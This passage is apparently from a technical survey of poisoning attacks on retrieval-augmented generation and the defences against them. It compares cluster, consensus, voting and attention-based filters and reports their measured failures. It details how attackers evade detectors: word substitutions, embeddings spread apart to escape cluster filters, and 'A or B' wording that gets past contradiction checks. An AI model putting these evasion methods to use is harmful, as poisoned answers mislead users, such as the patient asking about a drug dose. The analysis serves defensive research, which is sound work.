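Let R be the cosine between an entry and the most similar past query. If the detector's score is D = g(R), where g always increases with R, then

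∇D = g′(R) ∇R

with g′(R) > 0. The gradients point the same way, so any small continuous change to the embedding that lowers the suspicion score also lowers the entry's similarity to that query and makes it harder to retrieve. The version that Gowda recommends for use also averages over all past queries, which weakens the link.

When a detector's score is not an increasing function of similarity to the query, Gowda proves that, for some choice of thresholds, an attacker can continuously move an embedding to a point that ranks high and is not flagged. Mahalanobis distance and DRS are both such scores, because two documents equally similar to the query can lie at very different distances from the clean data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any text has such an embedding, or that the attack works for the threshold a given defender has chosen.

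Even MEMSAD's guarantee covers only smooth movements of the embedding, not changes of wording. If replacing one word with a synonym moves the embedding by at most ε, then r replacements change both the score and the similarity to the query by at most rε. An entry just above the threshold can fall below it while keeping its retrieval rank. When Gowda searched for such replacements in three attacks, 3.8 to 5.1 per entry were enough for 80% to 100% of entries to pass the detector, with no measured loss of retrieval. Similarity to the query changed by only 0.01 to 0.02.

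Many entries would have passed without rewriting, so the rewriting explains only part of this success. In the main test, MEMSAD caught 40% of the unedited entries from one attack, 20% from another, and either none or all from the third, depending on how the defender calibrated it. Gowda also reports that one attack still met the condition for guaranteed detection after the substitutions, even though 80% of its entries passed. Both results can be true only if the reported margin hides variation between entries or if those entries failed another condition of the guarantee. The experiment also assumes that the substitutions don't change the payload's effect, so it meets only part of the standard that Kumar and Sahaym set.

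A detector that withstands its designers' adaptive attacks can still be fragile. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) report that RAGuard withstood two such attacks. But Kumar and Sahaym's survey found no test of RAGuard on poison without the copied question, and their re-implementation missed most of that poison.

The security analysis by Cheng and colleagues has a related weakness. It bounds the share of poison that survives RAGuard's three tests by multiplying their miss rates. If each test misses half of the poison, the bound is 12.5%. This is correct if the tests fail independently, but an attacker who writes documents to pass all three makes the failures coincide, and up to 50% of the poison can then survive.

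RAGuard's similarity test also needs a carefully chosen threshold. It flags texts whose similarity to the query is above the 97.5th percentile for a random sample of the collection. In the full Natural Questions collection, about 67,000 texts are above that percentile for any query, so applying the rule literally would flag everything the retriever returns. Kumar and Sahaym instead set the threshold using clean documents retrieved for other queries.

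Work outside retrieval suggests how to test an attacker who accepts doing less damage to avoid detection. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict numbers and lets the attacker choose a weight α between damage and stealth. The attacker cares only about damage at α = 1 and almost only about stealth at α = 0.1. As α rose, prediction errors grew and more of the poison fell outside the clean distribution. At α = 0.1, most of the defences were worse than no defence.

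The same experiment with DRS would vary how strongly the attacker penalises the DRS score and measure, at each setting, how often the poison is retrieved, changes the answer and is detected. The attacker could improve little in the general collection, where 85% of the original passages were already retrieved and passed the detector. The medical collection would be more informative, because DRS caught 30% of the poison there before any editing.

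## Distance among the retrieved documents and the honest majority

A defender can also judge a document by comparing it with the others retrieved for the same query. This needs no reference set, so an attacker has none to contaminate. But the defender must assume something about where poisoned documents lie relative to the other retrieved documents, and published filters make opposite assumptions.

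TrustRAG, RAGDefender and GuardRAG assume that the documents planted for one query are unusually similar to one another, so they look for a tight cluster and remove it. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the poisoned documents are a minority that differs from the rest. Its filter estimates the position that most of the documents share and removes those far from it.

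### Clusters and consensus

Simplified versions of the two rules show when each rule fails. Suppose the retriever returns five documents with two-dimensional embeddings. The cluster rule removes any group of three or more documents all within 0.5 of one another. The consensus rule computes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the five documents, and keeps the three documents nearest to it.

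| Poisoned documents | Clean documents | Cluster rule | Consensus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Removes nothing | Keeps three clean documents |
| (4, 4), (4.1, 4), (4, 4.1) | (0, 0), (1, 0) | Removes all the poison | Keeps only the poison |
| (4, 4), (5, 4), (4, 5) | (0, 0), (1, 0) | Removes nothing | Keeps only the poison |

With one poisoned document, the geometric median is at about (0.79, 0.79). The poisoned document is 4.5 from that point and the furthest clean document is 1.1, so the consensus rule works. The cluster rule finds no cluster. With three nearly identical poisoned documents, the geometric median is exactly at (4, 4), so the consensus rule drops both clean documents, while the cluster rule removes the poisoned ones. In the last row, the poisoned documents are still the majority but are no closer together than the two clean ones, and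 both rules fail.

If we swap the labels in the middle row, three clean leaflets have nearly the same content and the two poisoned documents lie elsewhere. The cluster rule would delete the three leaflets, and the consensus rule would keep them. The positions haven't changed, so no rule based on positions alone can be right in both cases. The defender has to know something else, such as whether the attacker can fill more than half of the retrieved set.

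### How retrieval raises the contamination fraction

The consensus rule depends on an honest majority, meaning that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned. Poisoned documents are nearly always a minority of a large collection, but they may make up half or more of the documents retrieved for a targeted query.

In the HotpotQA test in *CamoDocs*, the attacker planted ten documents for each of 100 questions. These 1,000 documents made up 0.019% of a collection of 5.2 million. For the targeted questions, however, an average of 4.7 of the five retrieved documents, or 94%, were poisoned. Retrieval had raised the poisoned share almost 5,000-fold, far past one half, the breakdown point of the best majority rules.

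This happens because the retriever selects for the property that the attacker has worked on. If b planted documents all rank above the clean ones, the contamination fraction in a retrieved set of k documents is b/k, or 1 if b is larger than k. An honest majority then requires

k ≥ 2b + 1

This condition doesn't depend on the size of the collection. The defender would have to retrieve at least 21 documents to outnumber ten planted ones. Planting an eleventh takes the attacker little effort, but every extra retrieved document lengthens the prompt, and documents further down the ranking are less likely to be relevant. The defender also doesn't know b.

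Attackers don't always try to poison a majority of the retrieved documents. CorruptRAG plants a single text per query, so honest documents are still the majority in any set of three or more. A defence therefore has to work whether one document is poisoned or ten are.

### Filters that remove a tight cluster

In its first stage, TrustRAG uses K-means, a standard clustering method, to divide the embeddings of the retrieved documents into two groups. It removes a group if the average cosine similarity among its documents exceeds a limit, 0.88 by default. In the second stage, a language model compares the remaining documents with information from its training about the question, and TrustRAG drops those that conflict. Only the first stage is a distance-based detector, so the combined results don't measure how well distance-based detection works alone.

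*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes RAGDefender, which first estimates how many of the retrieved documents are poisoned. For questions that one passage can answer, it divides the documents into two clusters and picks out the five words that best characterise the whole set. If more than half of the documents contain at least three of these words, it uses the size of the larger cluster as its estimate. Otherwise, it uses the size of the smaller one. For questions that require several passages, it counts the documents whose mean and median similarity to the others are both higher than is typical for the set.

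Given the estimate, n, RAGDefender lists the n(n − 1)/2 most similar pairs of documents, which is the number of pairs that n documents can form. It scores each document by adding up the squared similarities of the listed pairs it belongs to, then removes the n documents with the highest scores. Since n can be more than half of the set, the method doesn't need an honest majority. Kim, Lee and Koo tested it with up to six poisoned passages for every clean one. At four to one on Natural Questions, it reduced attack success from 89% to 2% with Google's Gemini as the generator.

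GuardRAG retrieves ten documents instead of five and drops near-copies (cosine similarity of 0.98 or more). It then clusters the remaining documents, merging them up to a distance limit that depends on the query. To set the limit, it sorts each document's distance to its nearest neighbour and takes the middle of the largest gap. If the sorted distances were 0.30, 0.32, 0.33, 0.70 and 0.75, for example, the limit would be 0.515. GuardRAG skips clustering if the limit is above about 0.70, because clean documents for the same query are often that close.

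Each cluster of three or more documents then gets a suspicion score:

relevance × log(size + 1) / spread

Relevance is the cosine similarity between the query and the cluster's centre, and spread is the average distance of the cluster's documents from that centre. GuardRAG removes only the cluster with the highest score. One or two poisoned documents are therefore kept unless they fall into a cluster with clean ones.

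As evidence for the cluster assumption, *GuardRAG* reports that poisoned documents were closer to one another than to clean documents in 896 of 900 cases across three attacks and three datasets. In 862 cases, all the retrieved poison fell in the same cluster. These results support the assumption for existing attacks, but the distance comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because clean documents that agree with one another could pass the same test. The filter's error rates are better evidence, since it removed 95% to 100% of the original PoisonedRAG passages and 3% to 10% of the clean documents, depending on the dataset.

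None of the three attacks was designed to keep its documents apart. The attack in *CamoDocs*, published two months earlier, was.

### Poison that spreads out

CamoDocs aims to produce documents that carry the false answer, omit the question and have embeddings far from one another. Its HotpotQA tests covered 1,000 questions in ten batches. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as the generator, the attack succeeded against TrustRAG for 11.5% of questions without the step that spreads the embeddings out, and for 28.7% with it. Adding a final step that makes the text more readable raised the success rate to 29.1%.

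The gain came from spreading the poisoned documents apart, not from editing the text as such. When the researchers made the same number of changes at random, success was 16.3%. The average cosine between poisoned documents for the same question was 0.90 after random changes, above TrustRAG's limit of 0.88, and 0.84 in the full attack, below it.

*CamoDocs* doesn't report the success rate without a defence, which is needed to judge these percentages, but it was probably about 76%. The attack succeeded 75.9% of the time against a perplexity filter that can have removed hardly any poisoned documents, because its cut-off was about 20,500 and their perplexity averaged about 400. Success was 76.2% against another weak defence, rewording each question before retrieval.

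The researchers fitted an isolation forest to the five retrieved documents and removed the two that were easiest to isolate. Attack success was still 76.1%, so the filter apparently gave no protection. On average, only 0.3 of the five documents were clean, so the three that remained were nearly all poisoned. The table compares isolation forest with TrustRAG on three attacks, again on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B. It uses the perplexity filter in place of a baseline with no defence.

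| Attack | Documents planted per question | Perplexity filter | Isolation forest | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 65.1% | 61.6% | 8.2% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 85.5% | 53.2% | 30.0% |
| CamoDocs | 10 | 75.9% | 76.1% | 29.1% |

Isolation forest helped most against CorruptRAG, whose single document can be an outlier, while TrustRAG did best against PoisonedRAG, whose documents form a cluster. Planting ten CorruptRAG documents per question instead of one reduced the attack's success rate against TrustRAG from 30.0% to 8.3%, because the extra copies formed a cluster that TrustRAG could remove. More documents can also hurt an attacker who tries to spread them out. With 25 CamoDocs documents per question instead of ten, the attack's success rate against TrustRAG fell from 29.1% to 19.0%.

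TrustRAG still reduced the success of CamoDocs from about 76% to 29%, but most of that reduction probably came from the language model's knowledge, not from distances. The researchers also tested TrustRAG with DBSCAN, a clustering method that forms clusters only where points are dense. DBSCAN labelled almost every document as noise, so the clustering removed nothing, yet attack success was only 37% to 39%. With TrustRAG's original clustering method, attack success also varied by generator, from 29.1% of questions with Llama-3.1-8B to 8.3% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

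Quan and colleagues placed a single PoisonedRAG document among ten retrieved ones, so the poison could not form a cluster of its own. With Mistral-7B as the generator, TrustRAG still reduced attack success on Natural Questions from 40% to 18%.

### The price of spreading out

Documents that all have to rank highly for one query can't be arbitrarily far apart. For any set of embeddings, the following identity holds, where "their centre" is the average of the poisoned embeddings:

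mean squared distance to the query = mean squared distance to their centre + squared distance from their centre to the query

The last term is never negative, so on average the poisoned documents are at least as close to their own centre as to the query. *CamoDocs* derives this as a trade-off between retrieval and dispersion.

For embeddings of length one, the earlier limit on how close one document can be to many queries also applies to how close many documents can be to one query. Ten documents that just meet TrustRAG's threshold of 0.88 can have an average cosine with the query of up to 0.94. An attacker could therefore place ten documents very close to the query without forming a cluster that TrustRAG would remove. Clean passages usually lie much further away, so poisoned documents don't need to be nearly that close to outrank them.

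In practice, CamoDocs lost more than this calculation suggests. The next table gives its success rates, with PoisonedRAG's in brackets, for the same generator.

| Dataset | Isolation forest | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.1% (61.6%) | 29.1% (8.2%) |
| Natural Questions | 41.7% (64.7%) | 9.1% (6.1%) |
| MS MARCO | 24.5% (58.7%) | 15.6% (12.4%) |

The attack works best on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, CamoDocs beat PoisonedRAG by only about three percentage points against TrustRAG and did much worse against isolation forest. Poor retrieval is the likely reason. When the researchers put the question back in front of each document, success under isolation forest rose to 71.3% on Natural Questions and 69.8% on MS MARCO. But the added question also makes the documents easy to detect, since a search for copied questions cut success to 7.2% and 11.9%.

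### Adaptive tests of RAGDefender and GuardRAG

Kim, Lee and Koo tested RAGDefender against attackers who knew how it worked, using MS MARCO and two poisoned passages for every clean one. When the attacker tried to make the poisoned passages less similar to one another, RAGDefender reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 15%. Three other attacks reworded the passages to disguise shared vocabulary or sentence structure, and these succeeded 8% to 13% of the time. Ordinary PoisonedRAG passages at the same ratio succeeded 4% to 10% of the time, depending on the generator.

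RAGDefender held up fairly well here, and its design may explain why. TrustRAG compares similarity with a fixed limit, so an attacker only has to get below that limit. RAGDefender ranks the pairs in each retrieved set, so making poisoned passages less similar to each other helps the attacker little unless they become less similar than the clean ones. How well these results apply to stronger attacks depends on how far apart the attacker managed to spread the passages. A cruder change to the poison raised RAGDefender's miss rate in Kumar and Sahaym's re-tests, which suggests some caution.

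*GuardRAG* reports two adaptive tests on HotpotQA. In one, the attacker divided five poisoned documents into groups of three and two with different content. GuardRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 76% to 6%, but the two groups evidently nearly always fell into the same cluster. GuardRAG removes only one cluster per query, so if the groups had formed separate clusters, it could have removed at most three of the five documents. It removed 99% of the poisoned documents.

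The other attacker could see how the defence responded and chose documents that were less concentrated but still ranked highly. GuardRAG then removed only 72% of the poison. It still cut attack success from 77% to 23%, but 23% is almost four times the success rate of the weaker attack, and only 64% of answers were correct, compared with 88% under the weaker attack. Feedback from the defence is a strong advantage, though an attacker who can query a public system may get some of it.

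### Clean documents that form a cluster

Clean documents often resemble one another too, particularly when several sources report the same facts. *GuardRAG* tested this by adding paraphrases of correct passages to collections that contained no poison. The filter removed 3.6 documents per query as a suspicious cluster, and the share of correct answers fell from 90% to 72%. Near-identical copies did not cause this drop, because the filter had already reduced them to one. The filter thus reduces accuracy most when several independently worded documents agree, which is when the clean evidence is strongest.

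RAGDefender's published rule for simple questions removes at least one document from every retrieved set, even when none are poisoned. The rule always splits the documents into two non-empty clusters, so its estimate of the number of poisoned documents is never zero. For a query that returns five clean documents, the false-positive rate is therefore at least 20%.

In tests of Llama-3.1-8B with no poison in the collection, the largest loss of accuracy came from TrustRAG on NeoQA, a benchmark of invented news events that no language model can have learned about in training.

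| | Documents removed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| NeoQA, no defence | 0% | 29.13% |
| NeoQA, TrustRAG | 91.48% | 5.79% |
| NeoQA, no retrieval | 100% | 3.28% |
| HotpotQA, no defence | 0% | 49.10% |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 12.78% | 43.70% |
| HotpotQA, no retrieval | 100% | 37.20% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG was hardly better than answering without any documents. Most of this loss does not show up on HotpotQA, because the model can already answer many of the questions without the documents that a filter removes. Most tests of these filters use HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which are all several years old.

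Clustering explains only part of the loss on NeoQA. With TrustRAG's similarity limit raised from 0.88 to 0.99, clustering should remove only near-identical groups, yet the filter still removed 64% of the documents. The second stage probably removed many of these, since the events were invented and the articles couldn't agree with anything the model had learned. But clustering contributed too, since lowering the limit to 0.80 raised removals to 97%. Articles about the same event evidently resemble one another about as closely as poisoned documents do.

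TrustRAG also removed fewer documents with an attack than without one. With CamoDocs poison added to NeoQA, TrustRAG removed 55% of the retrieved documents, and the attack succeeded for 23% of questions.

### How RAGSentinel finds a consensus

RAGSentinel examines how each document changes an encoder's response to the question, instead of using the document's own embedding. Quan and colleagues reason that this change reflects the answer a document supports, as well as its topic. The encoder is separate from the generator and, usually, from the retriever. By default the system retrieves ten documents, and the filter proceeds as follows:

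1. Encode the question alone and then together with each document, and subtract the first vector from each of the others. The difference is the document's shift.
2. Keep only the coordinates that respond strongly to at least one document.
3. Shorten any shift that is much longer than usual. The limit is the median length plus the median absolute deviation.
4. Subtract the average shift from every shift, which removes what the documents have in common. What is left is the document's residual.
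5. Compute the geometric median of the residuals. Score each document by the angle between its residual and that median, combined with the angles between its residual and the most similar others.
6. Discard documents with high scores, and give the generator at most half of the retrieved set.

The geometric median is suitable because, unlike a mean, it gives every document the same influence regardless of distance. The unit vectors pointing from the median to each document add up to zero, though this condition needs a slight adjustment if the median coincides with a document.

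This balance limits how far the poison can move the median. Let k′ of the k retrieved documents be poisoned, let Δ be the largest distance between two clean documents, and let T be the distance from the geometric median to the clean documents' centre. If T is greater than Δ, each clean document pulls the median back towards that centre with a force of at least (T − Δ)/(T + Δ), and each poisoned document pulls it away with a force of at most 1. The forces can balance only if

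(k − k′)(T − Δ)/(T + Δ) ≤ k′

which rearranges to

T ≤ Δ · k/(k − 2k′)

The factor k/(k − 2k′) grows without limit as the poisoned share of the set approaches half. With ten documents, it is 1.25 if one is poisoned and 5 if four are. The bound is also proportional to Δ, which tends to be large in high dimensions, consistent with Diakonikolas and Kane's result on the geometric median.

### What the theorem requires

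Quan and colleagues use this bound to prove that RAGSentinel passes exactly half of the retrieved documents, rounded up, and that none of them is poisoned. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned.
- The clean residuals lie close together and point in similar directions, and their centre is not at zero.
- Every poisoned residual differs in direction from every clean one by at least a fixed amount, γ.

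It also requires these differences to be large enough relative to the spread of the clean documents. For example, the clean centre must be further from zero than Δ · k/(k − 2k′), because otherwise the geometric median could land at zero, where it has no direction.

That condition is stricter than it looks. All the residuals together average zero, because step 4 subtracts the mean. The clean centre and the poisoned centre therefore lie on opposite sides of zero, and the distance between them is k/k′ times the clean centre's distance from zero. To satisfy the condition, this gap must exceed

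Δ · k² / [k′(k − 2k′)]

With one poisoned document in ten, the gap must be more than 12.5 times the largest distance between two clean documents, so the clean documents would have to be almost identical by comparison. The table gives this requirement for ten documents and the results Quan and colleagues measured with PoisonedRAG, averaged over three datasets.

| Poisoned documents in ten | Factor k/(k − 2k′) | Gap required, in units of Δ | Attack success | Correct answers |
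|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 6% | 68% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 8.3 | 12% | 61% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 22% | 53% |
| 4 | 5 | 12.5 | 36% | 44% |

Attack success rose sixfold while clean documents were still in the majority, so the honest majority that the theorem requires does not guarantee safety in practice. Most of the paper's tests use one poisoned document in ten, the easiest case in the table, whereas the usual PoisonedRAG attack plants five.

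The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that poisoned residuals are separated from clean ones. Quan and colleagues write in their introduction that asserting a wrong answer leaves a trace that changes to the text cannot erase. In their remark on the theorem, however, they only describe the conditions under which the filter should work and don't claim that every false document meets them. Nobody can say in advance whether the residual would stand out for the hospital leaflet with a changed dose. The encoder receives the question along with the leaflet, so its output may reflect the dose more strongly than an ordinary embedding does.

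Worked examples in the paper show that the filter can succeed even when the theorem doesn't apply. The proof requires every poisoned document to score higher than every clean one. For a question about the age at which savers can withdraw money from a US retirement account, one clean document scored 1.95 and one of the two poisoned documents scored 1.84. RAGSentinel still removed both poisoned documents, along with that clean one.

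Another example shows that the score measures conformity, not relevance. The question asked which station broadcast an episode of an American comedy. The most typical of the ten documents was about an educational video on teenage love, and the document that named the station came third. Some scores in these examples are as high as 3.96, although the published formula averages two numbers that cannot exceed 2. The examples apparently use a different version of the score.

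With Mistral-7B and a single poisoned document, RAGSentinel reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 40% to 4% on Natural Questions, from 60% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 34% to 5% on MS MARCO. Without an attack, the filter lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by at most 5 percentage points, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 7 points on Natural Questions, 15 on HotpotQA and 14 on MS MARCO. Quan and colleagues report that the filter wrongly flagged only 3% to 6% of clean documents in the PoisonedRAG tests. That figure excludes documents dropped by the final limit on how many the generator receives. If nine of ten documents are clean and the limit is five, at least four clean ones never reach the generator.

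### Adaptive attackers and a secret encoder

Quan and colleagues tested three attackers who knew every step of RAGSentinel. Each generated 50 PoisonedRAG documents per question and planted the one most likely to pass the filter. One aimed for a residual close to the consensus, another for a strong shift that the filter would not shorten, and the third for a shift mostly in coordinates that the filter ignores.

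| Dataset | Ordinary PoisonedRAG | Close to the consensus | Not shortened | Ignored coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 4% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
| HotpotQA | 9% | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| MS MARCO | 5% | 7% | 11% | 7% |

The increases are small, and with 100 questions per dataset, a difference of two points is about two questions. The attackers were also weak. Each planted only one document, giving up the chance to form a majority, and chose it from 50 that nobody had written to evade the filter. If none of the 50 had a residual near the consensus, choosing the best one could achieve little. Gowda's word substitutions were a much more thorough search.

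Under the test's rules, the attackers couldn't query the defender's encoder, compute its gradients or see which documents the filter removed. They simulated the filter with BGE-M3, a public encoder that is also RAGSentinel's default. If the defender used the default in this test, the attackers had in effect guessed the encoder correctly, and the results are weak evidence of the value of keeping it secret. If the defender used another encoder, the results don't show what happens when the attacker finds out which one.

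Keeping the encoder secret can make an attack harder, but it gives little protection if the defender picks from a short list of popular public models, because an attacker can try several and look for documents that pass with all of them. In the *CamoDocs* tests, the attackers spread out their documents using a different encoder from the one in the victim's retriever. The success rate against TrustRAG was 29.1% when the retriever was Contriever, 25.0% with a recent open model and 20.9% with a commercial encoder from OpenAI. Distance between documents thus seems to carry over between encoders better than high rankings across many queries do. Zhong and colleagues' passages rarely ranked highly for many queries on a second encoder.

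A defender could train a private encoder instead of choosing a public one. The attacker would then have no copy to experiment with, but might still learn from the system's answers which documents had passed the detector. Quan and colleagues leave open the case of an attacker who can query the encoder directly.

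## Limiting a document's influence, and signals other than distance

A retrieval system can limit how much each document affects the answer without having to identify the poisoned ones. Similarly, in robust statistics, Huber's compromise between the mean and the median keeps every value in the sample but limits how far each one can pull the estimate. A poisoned document that matches the clean ones perfectly will pass any distance-based detector, but it can do little harm if the system caps its effect on the answer and enough clean documents contradict it.

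### One answer from each document

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a system of this type, RobustRAG, in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. An ordinary generator reads all the retrieved documents at once, so a single false one can override the rest. RobustRAG has the generator answer from each document separately, so a poisoned document can change only one answer. It then combines the answers, leaving out the "I don't know" replies that the generator gives when a document contains nothing relevant.

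For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote. Suppose the attacker gets k′ documents into a retrieved set of k. These push out the k′ lowest-ranked honest documents, leaving k − k′. If the leading answer among the remaining honest documents is more than k′ votes ahead of the runner-up, the attacker cannot change the result, because k′ documents add at most k′ votes. This holds whatever the planted documents contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

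Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG counts how many answers contain each keyword and discards keywords whose count is below a threshold. The generator then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any documents. Another version has the generator read each document separately and adds up the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one document can change any token's total by at most 1.

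The keyword threshold in the short-answer tests was the smaller of 3 and 0.2n, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With n = 10, a keyword has to appear in two answers, so it takes two poisoned documents to add a keyword that appears in no other answer. With n = 5 or fewer, one appearance is enough, so the false answer reaches the final step alongside the true one.

With one poisoned document among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26–38% of short-answer ones. The attacks they ran against the defence succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 97% on short-answer questions without it. The guaranteed accuracy fell as the number of poisoned documents rose, reaching zero at five out of ten.

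### The largest set of documents that agree

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts from separate answers but uses them to choose documents. A model trained to recognise contradictions compares every pair of answers. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and the generator reads only that set. If two sets are equally large, the system picks the one with the higher-ranked documents. For up to 20 documents, checking every possible set takes milliseconds.

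If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the documents are poisoned, the chosen set consists of exactly the honest documents. This is because the honest documents agree with one another, so they form a set of more than k/2 documents. Any set that contains a poisoned document must leave out every honest one, so it has fewer than k/2.

A second theorem allows the checker to make mistakes, but it tolerates poison in only a fifth of the documents and holds only when k is large. For 50 documents, ten of them poisoned, one choice of the theorem's constants lets the checker miss about a quarter of the contradictions between honest and poisoned documents. It may report a false contradiction between two honest documents only about 0.6% of the time. The theorem also treats the checker's mistakes as independent, but a wording that hides the contradiction with one honest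 answer will probably hide the contradictions with the others too, since the honest answers are all the same.

Shen and colleagues noticed that the checker rarely treats "A or B" as contradicting "A", so they tested an attacker who plants an instruction to answer "A or B", where A is the true answer and B the false one. The test used 50 retrieved documents, too many to check every set, so the system drew 20 samples of two documents each, favouring high-ranked documents, and compared the answers from the samples.

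| Rank of the poisoned document | Poison selected, ordinary attack | Poison selected, adaptive attack | Correct answers, ordinary attack | Correct answers, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.4% | 72.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| 25 | 12.3% | 12.6% | 69.0% | 70.6% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 71.8% | 71.2% |

At the top rank, the adaptive attack got more poisoned documents past the checker, but accuracy didn't fall. When the generator received "A or B" alongside documents supporting A, it often answered A. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one attack, one generator, one dataset and one poisoned document per question. A stronger attacker would search for wording that asserts B outright and still gets past the checker.

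### A poisoned leaflet among five documents

Suppose a patient asks for the maximum daily dose of a heart drug, and the correct answer is 10 mg. The attacker's copy of the hospital leaflet gives 40 mg, and no distance score flags it. The table shows what a majority vote and a perfect contradiction checker would do with five retrieved documents.

| Doses given by honest documents | Doses given by poisoned documents | Majority vote | Largest set without contradictions |
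|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 10 | The four honest documents |
| 10, 10, 10 | 40, 40 | 10 | The three honest documents |
| 10, 10 | 40, 40, 40 | 40 | The three poisoned documents |
| 10, none, none | 40, 40 | 40 | The two poisoned documents |
| 10, 10, 20 | 20, 20 | 20 | The three documents that give 20 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | "10 or 40" | 10 | All five documents |

In the first row, the copied leaflet passes the detector but has only one vote. Both methods still work with two poisoned documents and fail with three, when honest documents are no longer the majority.

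In the fourth row, two poisoned documents are enough because two of the honest documents don't mention the dose. In the fifth, an outdated leaflet gives 20 mg, and the attacker supports that mistake instead of inventing a new one. The guarantees therefore depend on the number of honest documents that give the right answer, which may be far smaller than the total number of honest documents.

This restriction is serious in practice because, in the three question-answering datasets used by Shen and colleagues, only 19% to 31% of the retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word. That is two or three documents in a set of ten, and the usual PoisonedRAG attack plants five. For their tests with several poisoned documents, Shen and colleagues replaced the documents that lacked the answer with paraphrases of documents that had it. With four of ten documents poisoned in these edited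 sets, accuracy on one dataset was about 52% for ReliabilityRAG and 26% for RobustRAG. Both would probably do worse on unedited search results.

Kim and colleagues tested RobustRAG with five poisoned documents per question and ten retrieved. It reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 80% to 54% on Natural Questions, but only from 89.5% to 86% on HotpotQA.

### The cost in accuracy

Estimates of how much RobustRAG reduces accuracy when there is no attack differ widely. On Natural Questions, Xiang and colleagues, who designed RobustRAG, found that the keyword version lowered Llama-2's accuracy from 57% to 56%. Shen and colleagues measured a fall from 56% to 46% with Mistral-7B, and Kim and colleagues measured a fall from 59.5% to 38.5% with Llama-2. The teams used different prompts, documents and ways of marking answers. Since every team except the designers found a substantial loss, the loss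 in ordinary use is probably larger than one percentage point.

ReliabilityRAG had much smaller drawbacks in its designers' tests. Accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 66.6% to 66.0% with GPT-4o-mini and rose from 56.2% to 60.0% with Mistral-7B. With Mistral-7B and ten documents, the defence added about 0.4 seconds per question.

Both methods struggle with questions that need several documents. If one document names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither is enough on its own to answer where the film's director was born. Given either document alone, the generator replies "I don't know", and both methods drop such replies. RobustRAG then answers from the model's own memory. As with TrustRAG, an old benchmark such as HotpotQA can hide the loss. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG answered 59% of its questions correctly, compared with 51% for ordinary RAG. *PRA-RAG*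 (Tan, Zheng and colleagues) proposes another provably robust way to combine answers, partly because existing defences are unreliable when the generator knows little about the subject.

### Poison that must influence the answer

Voting uses disagreement between documents without identifying which are poisoned. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the disagreement should also reveal the poisoned documents, because if a few documents determine the answer against a clean majority, they must influence the generator more than the others do.

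They define stealth with a game in which an arbiter prepares two retrieved sets for the same query, one clean and one containing poison, and hands them to the defender in random order. The defender wins by picking the poisoned set. Guessing wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is |P(win) − ½|. An attack is τ-stealthy if no defender with a realistic amount of computing power has an advantage above τ. The limit from total variation distance applies even to a defender with unlimited computing power. The game is easier than the real task, where the defender receives only one set and has no clean version to compare it with.

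To estimate influence, Choudhary and colleagues add up the attention from the answer's tokens to each document and express it as a percentage of the total for all documents. If the variance of these percentages exceeds 26.2, a value they set from clean data, their filter removes the document with the largest share and repeats the check. It removes at most as many documents as the defender expects to be poisoned. If nine of ten documents receive equal attention, the filter removes the tenth when it receives more than about 25% of the total.

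In the game, comparing the variances identified the poisoned set 78% of the time on average, counting only attacks that had worked without a defence. The filter reduced one attack's success rate from 88% to 5%. It lowered clean accuracy by 4% to 6% on average and removed at least one document from about a quarter of the clean sets.

The researchers then attacked their own filter. Starting from PoisonedRAG passages, they searched for wording that kept the false answer likely while lowering the variance of the attention. Between 10% and 35% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the generator, dataset and search method, and the average was 22%. Each rate comes from only 20 questions, so 35% is seven successes. The researchers also favoured questions for which the original attack had already worked, which raises the rate.

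The search needed access to the generator and the exact honest documents, and it took up to five hours per question on one high-end processor. Choudhary and colleagues consider this impractical at scale, but five hours is not much for an attacker interested in one valuable question.

### Token probabilities and the generator's activations

Kim and colleagues' filter, GMTP, looks for words that attackers insert to raise a document's similarity to the query. It uses gradients to find up to ten tokens that affect the similarity most, hides each in turn, and measures the probability that BERT, a small language model, gives the hidden token based on the surrounding text. It then averages the five lowest probabilities and removes the document if the average is less than a tenth of the usual value for relevant clean documents.

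With the DPR retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents from three attacks. One attack used a language model to choose natural-sounding words, but none targeted GMTP's score. The filter also lowered the ranking quality of clean results on MS MARCO by a third, from an nDCG of 0.171 to 0.114.

Kim and colleagues did not test false documents written naturally, without inserted words. They suggest that an attacker couldn't be sure of getting such documents retrieved. Kumar and Sahaym's results weaken that argument, because the retriever still returned most of PoisonedRAG's passages when they didn't include the copied question.

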